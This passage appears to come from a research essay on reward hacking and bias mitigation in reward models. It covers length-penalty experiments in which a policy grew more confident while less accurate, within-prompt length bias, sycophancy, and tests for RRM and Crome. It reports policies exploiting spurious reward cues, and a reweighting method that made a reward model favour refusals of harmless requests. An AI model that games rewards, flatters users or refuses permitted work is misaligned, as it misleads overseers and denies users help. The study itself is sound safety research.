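| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
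| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls, so nothing has taken the place of length. It still qualifies because the definition counts a change in either direction. The theorem doesn't depend on confidence falling. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and quality would still fall by 0.1.

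The theorem shows that identical scores can accompany opposite outcomes, but not how often this happens, and the correlations Wen and colleagues found mean that accuracy does carry some information. When the benchmark's answers are sampled from the starting policy, a developer can also get around the theorem by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. But with $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores five points above another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

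Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores, so two reward models with the same accuracy can change a policy by very different amounts. If a correction halves every score, all the rankings stay the same, but the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in the original reward multiplies an answer's odds over another answer by 7.4 before the correction and by 2.7 after it.

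A companion theorem shows that it is enough to measure true quality and every listed spurious attribute, averaged over the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the classes. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and list the right attributes. Lamparth and colleagues accept that such a test can only support a claim of no substitution among the attributes measured.

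### What a length penalty did to a policy

They also produced a case of substitution in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a leading Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They did four runs for each value of $\lambda$.

| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
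| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At the higher penalty, the policy answered fewer trivia questions correctly while its stated confidence rose. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both effects and called the penalty a success.

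Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, in which a bias toward confidence replaces a bias toward length. Their explanation is plausible because hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to penalise it. However, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy. The penalty may mainly have damaged the policy's free-form answers, which would be closer to overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. They also measured confidence on trivia questions, although the policy had trained on UltraFeedback's general prompts.

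The loss of accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at the higher penalty. The policy's tendency to abandon an answer when a user objected did not change significantly. The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that such damage can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Two published corrections under selection

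Another experiment re-tested two length corrections, the score calibration of Huang and colleagues and the linear probe of Fein and colleagues. Before and after correction, five reward models each chose among 64 answers that a small Llama model had generated for each prompt.

The calibration worked very well by the usual check, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

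Suppose answers to "What is the capital of Peru?" have about 10 words and score about 1, while answers to "Explain relativity" have about 210 words and score about 5. Even if length doesn't affect the reward model's scores within each prompt, a straight line through all the answers has a slope of 0.02 points per word. Subtracting that line takes a full point from an answer relative to one 50 words shorter, which creates a bias against length when choosing between answers to the same prompt.

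The next table gives the correlation between reward and length within prompts. The win rates control for length and compare the answers the reward model chose after correction with those it chose before.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate | After probe | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
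| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

The probe looks better overall, but the comparison has limits. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both the re-test and the paper that introduced the probe, and they ran the calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. The calibration's effects on win rates are also small.

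In the AllenAI row, the probe brought the within-prompt correlation with length almost to zero, but the win rate fell further than in any other case. With the smallest Skywork model, the calibration left the strongest length bias in the table, but the answers improved slightly. Measuring length bias within prompts is better than pooling across prompts, but it still doesn't show whether the selected answers are good.

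Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on mitigating biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to establish successful mitigation. Five of the methods, including the two in the re-test, lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the policy's measured quality, but the papers didn't track enough other attributes to rule out contaminated success or substitution. There was too little evidence to classify the remaining thirteen.

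### Does the argument reach augmentation?

RRM and Crome don't subtract length or any other named attribute, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In an appendix on DPO, Lamparth and colleagues say they expect the same conclusion for methods that change the training data, but they offer no separate proof. They also distinguish RRM, which builds causal assumptions into its labels, from the corrections they study, which remove a statistical association.

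The gap in the proof seems easy to close. The four examples use two fixed rewards, $L + F + Q$ and $F + Q$, and their outcomes don't depend on how the developer got from one to the other. If augmentation removed the preference for length but left the preference for confidence, the four outcomes would be the same, so benchmark scores alone can't show that augmentation has reduced reward hacking either.

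However, these classes can misclassify even a perfect reward model. Suppose augmentation works perfectly and turns $L + F + Q$ (length, confidence and quality) into $Q$. In the starting policy, length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and confidence is independent of both. With $\beta = 1$, optimising the biased reward raises average quality by 1.5, while optimising the perfect reward raises it by only 1. Average confidence is 1 under the biased reward and 0 under the perfect one. Because quality is lower and another spurious attribute has changed, the perfect reward model is classed as harmful bias substitution.

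This happens partly because the biased reward has a larger spread and pushes the policy further, to a KL divergence of 2 nats instead of 0.5. When the perfect reward is rescaled to have the same spread on the benchmark's answers, as the paper recommends, it raises quality by 1.73 and beats the biased reward. The fall in confidence would still count against it, even though augmentation is meant to remove several biases at once. A fair test of RRM or Crome should therefore compare policies at equal KL divergence and check whether other spurious attributes have increased, not just changed.

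Defenders of augmentation can also argue that it leaves a policy fewer biases to exploit. A length penalty addresses only length, while swapped answers and irrelevant-query ties act on every cue visible without the prompt, including length and confident wording. If the reward model also learns to discount these cues in on-topic answers, suppressing one shouldn't make another more rewarding to exploit.

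Sycophancy is an exception because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. An answer that flattered the original user's mistaken belief no longer does so under an unrelated prompt, so a tie label there does not train the reward model to stop rewarding agreement. RRM's other pairs might even make sycophancy worse, since they train the model to prefer answers that fit their prompt. Crome offers some protection when the oracle rewrites an answer to correct a false belief, but this depends on which attributes the oracle lists.

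Length and agreement may also be linked. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers that models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A reward model that learned to favour short answers could therefore select more endorsements. The link is only a correlation, and it disappeared when they measured agreement by asking each model for a separate yes-or-no verdict.

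Data-side methods can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) that gives some preference pairs less weight to reduce bias. On one set of safety questions, the reward model's accuracy fell by 44 percentage points. The method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the model began to favour refusals of harmless requests. RRM's losses on safety in two of its reproductions may have a different cause, but they are another reason to measure unintended effects.

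### A test for an augmented reward model

The paper's proposed reporting standard asks developers to do four things:

- Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, and report the change in true quality.
- Track attributes that the method did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after correction.
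- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

They add that the judge of true quality should not use the same specification as the reward. This would rule out Crome's oracle as the judge, because a policy that had learned the oracle's preferences would score well when the oracle judged it.

RRM and Crome only partly meet this standard. Both papers report policy results and answer lengths, and the Crome paper also reports counts of harmful answers and refusals. Neither team measured how confident the trained policies were or how often they agreed with mistaken users.

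A decisive experiment would train an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on the same preference pairs, with a simple length correction for comparison. It would then run PPO or GRPO against each, long enough for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model to start getting worse. Without that decline, there would be no reward hacking for the other methods to reduce. Comparing the policies at the same KL divergence would prevent a reward model from looking safe only because its scores have a small spread.

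Researchers could measure part of true quality with questions that have checkable answers, and have people judge the rest without knowing which policy wrote which answer. Checking a fixed list of attributes isn't enough, because augmentation doesn't require specifying which attributes are spurious. Researchers could also apply the method of Movva and colleagues to the policies' answers, and look for any feature that became more common under the augmented reward model. People would then have to judge whether that feature makes the answers better.

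Researchers should also vary the amount of augmented data. If a small amount improves the policy and the full amount harms it, the method is sound but applied too heavily. If every amount harms it, the added pairs are probably teaching the reward model to ignore something that matters.

Augmentation would pass if quality peaked higher or declined later than with the ordinary reward model, and no spurious attribute grew in exchange. Detecting differences as small as those in the Crome paper would take large samples. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two rates near 50% requires about 4,400 independent answers per policy. It would also take several training runs to average out variation like that seen under the length penalty. This is affordable for small models, since Lamparth and colleagues ran their experiments on a single rented GPU or through paid interfaces.
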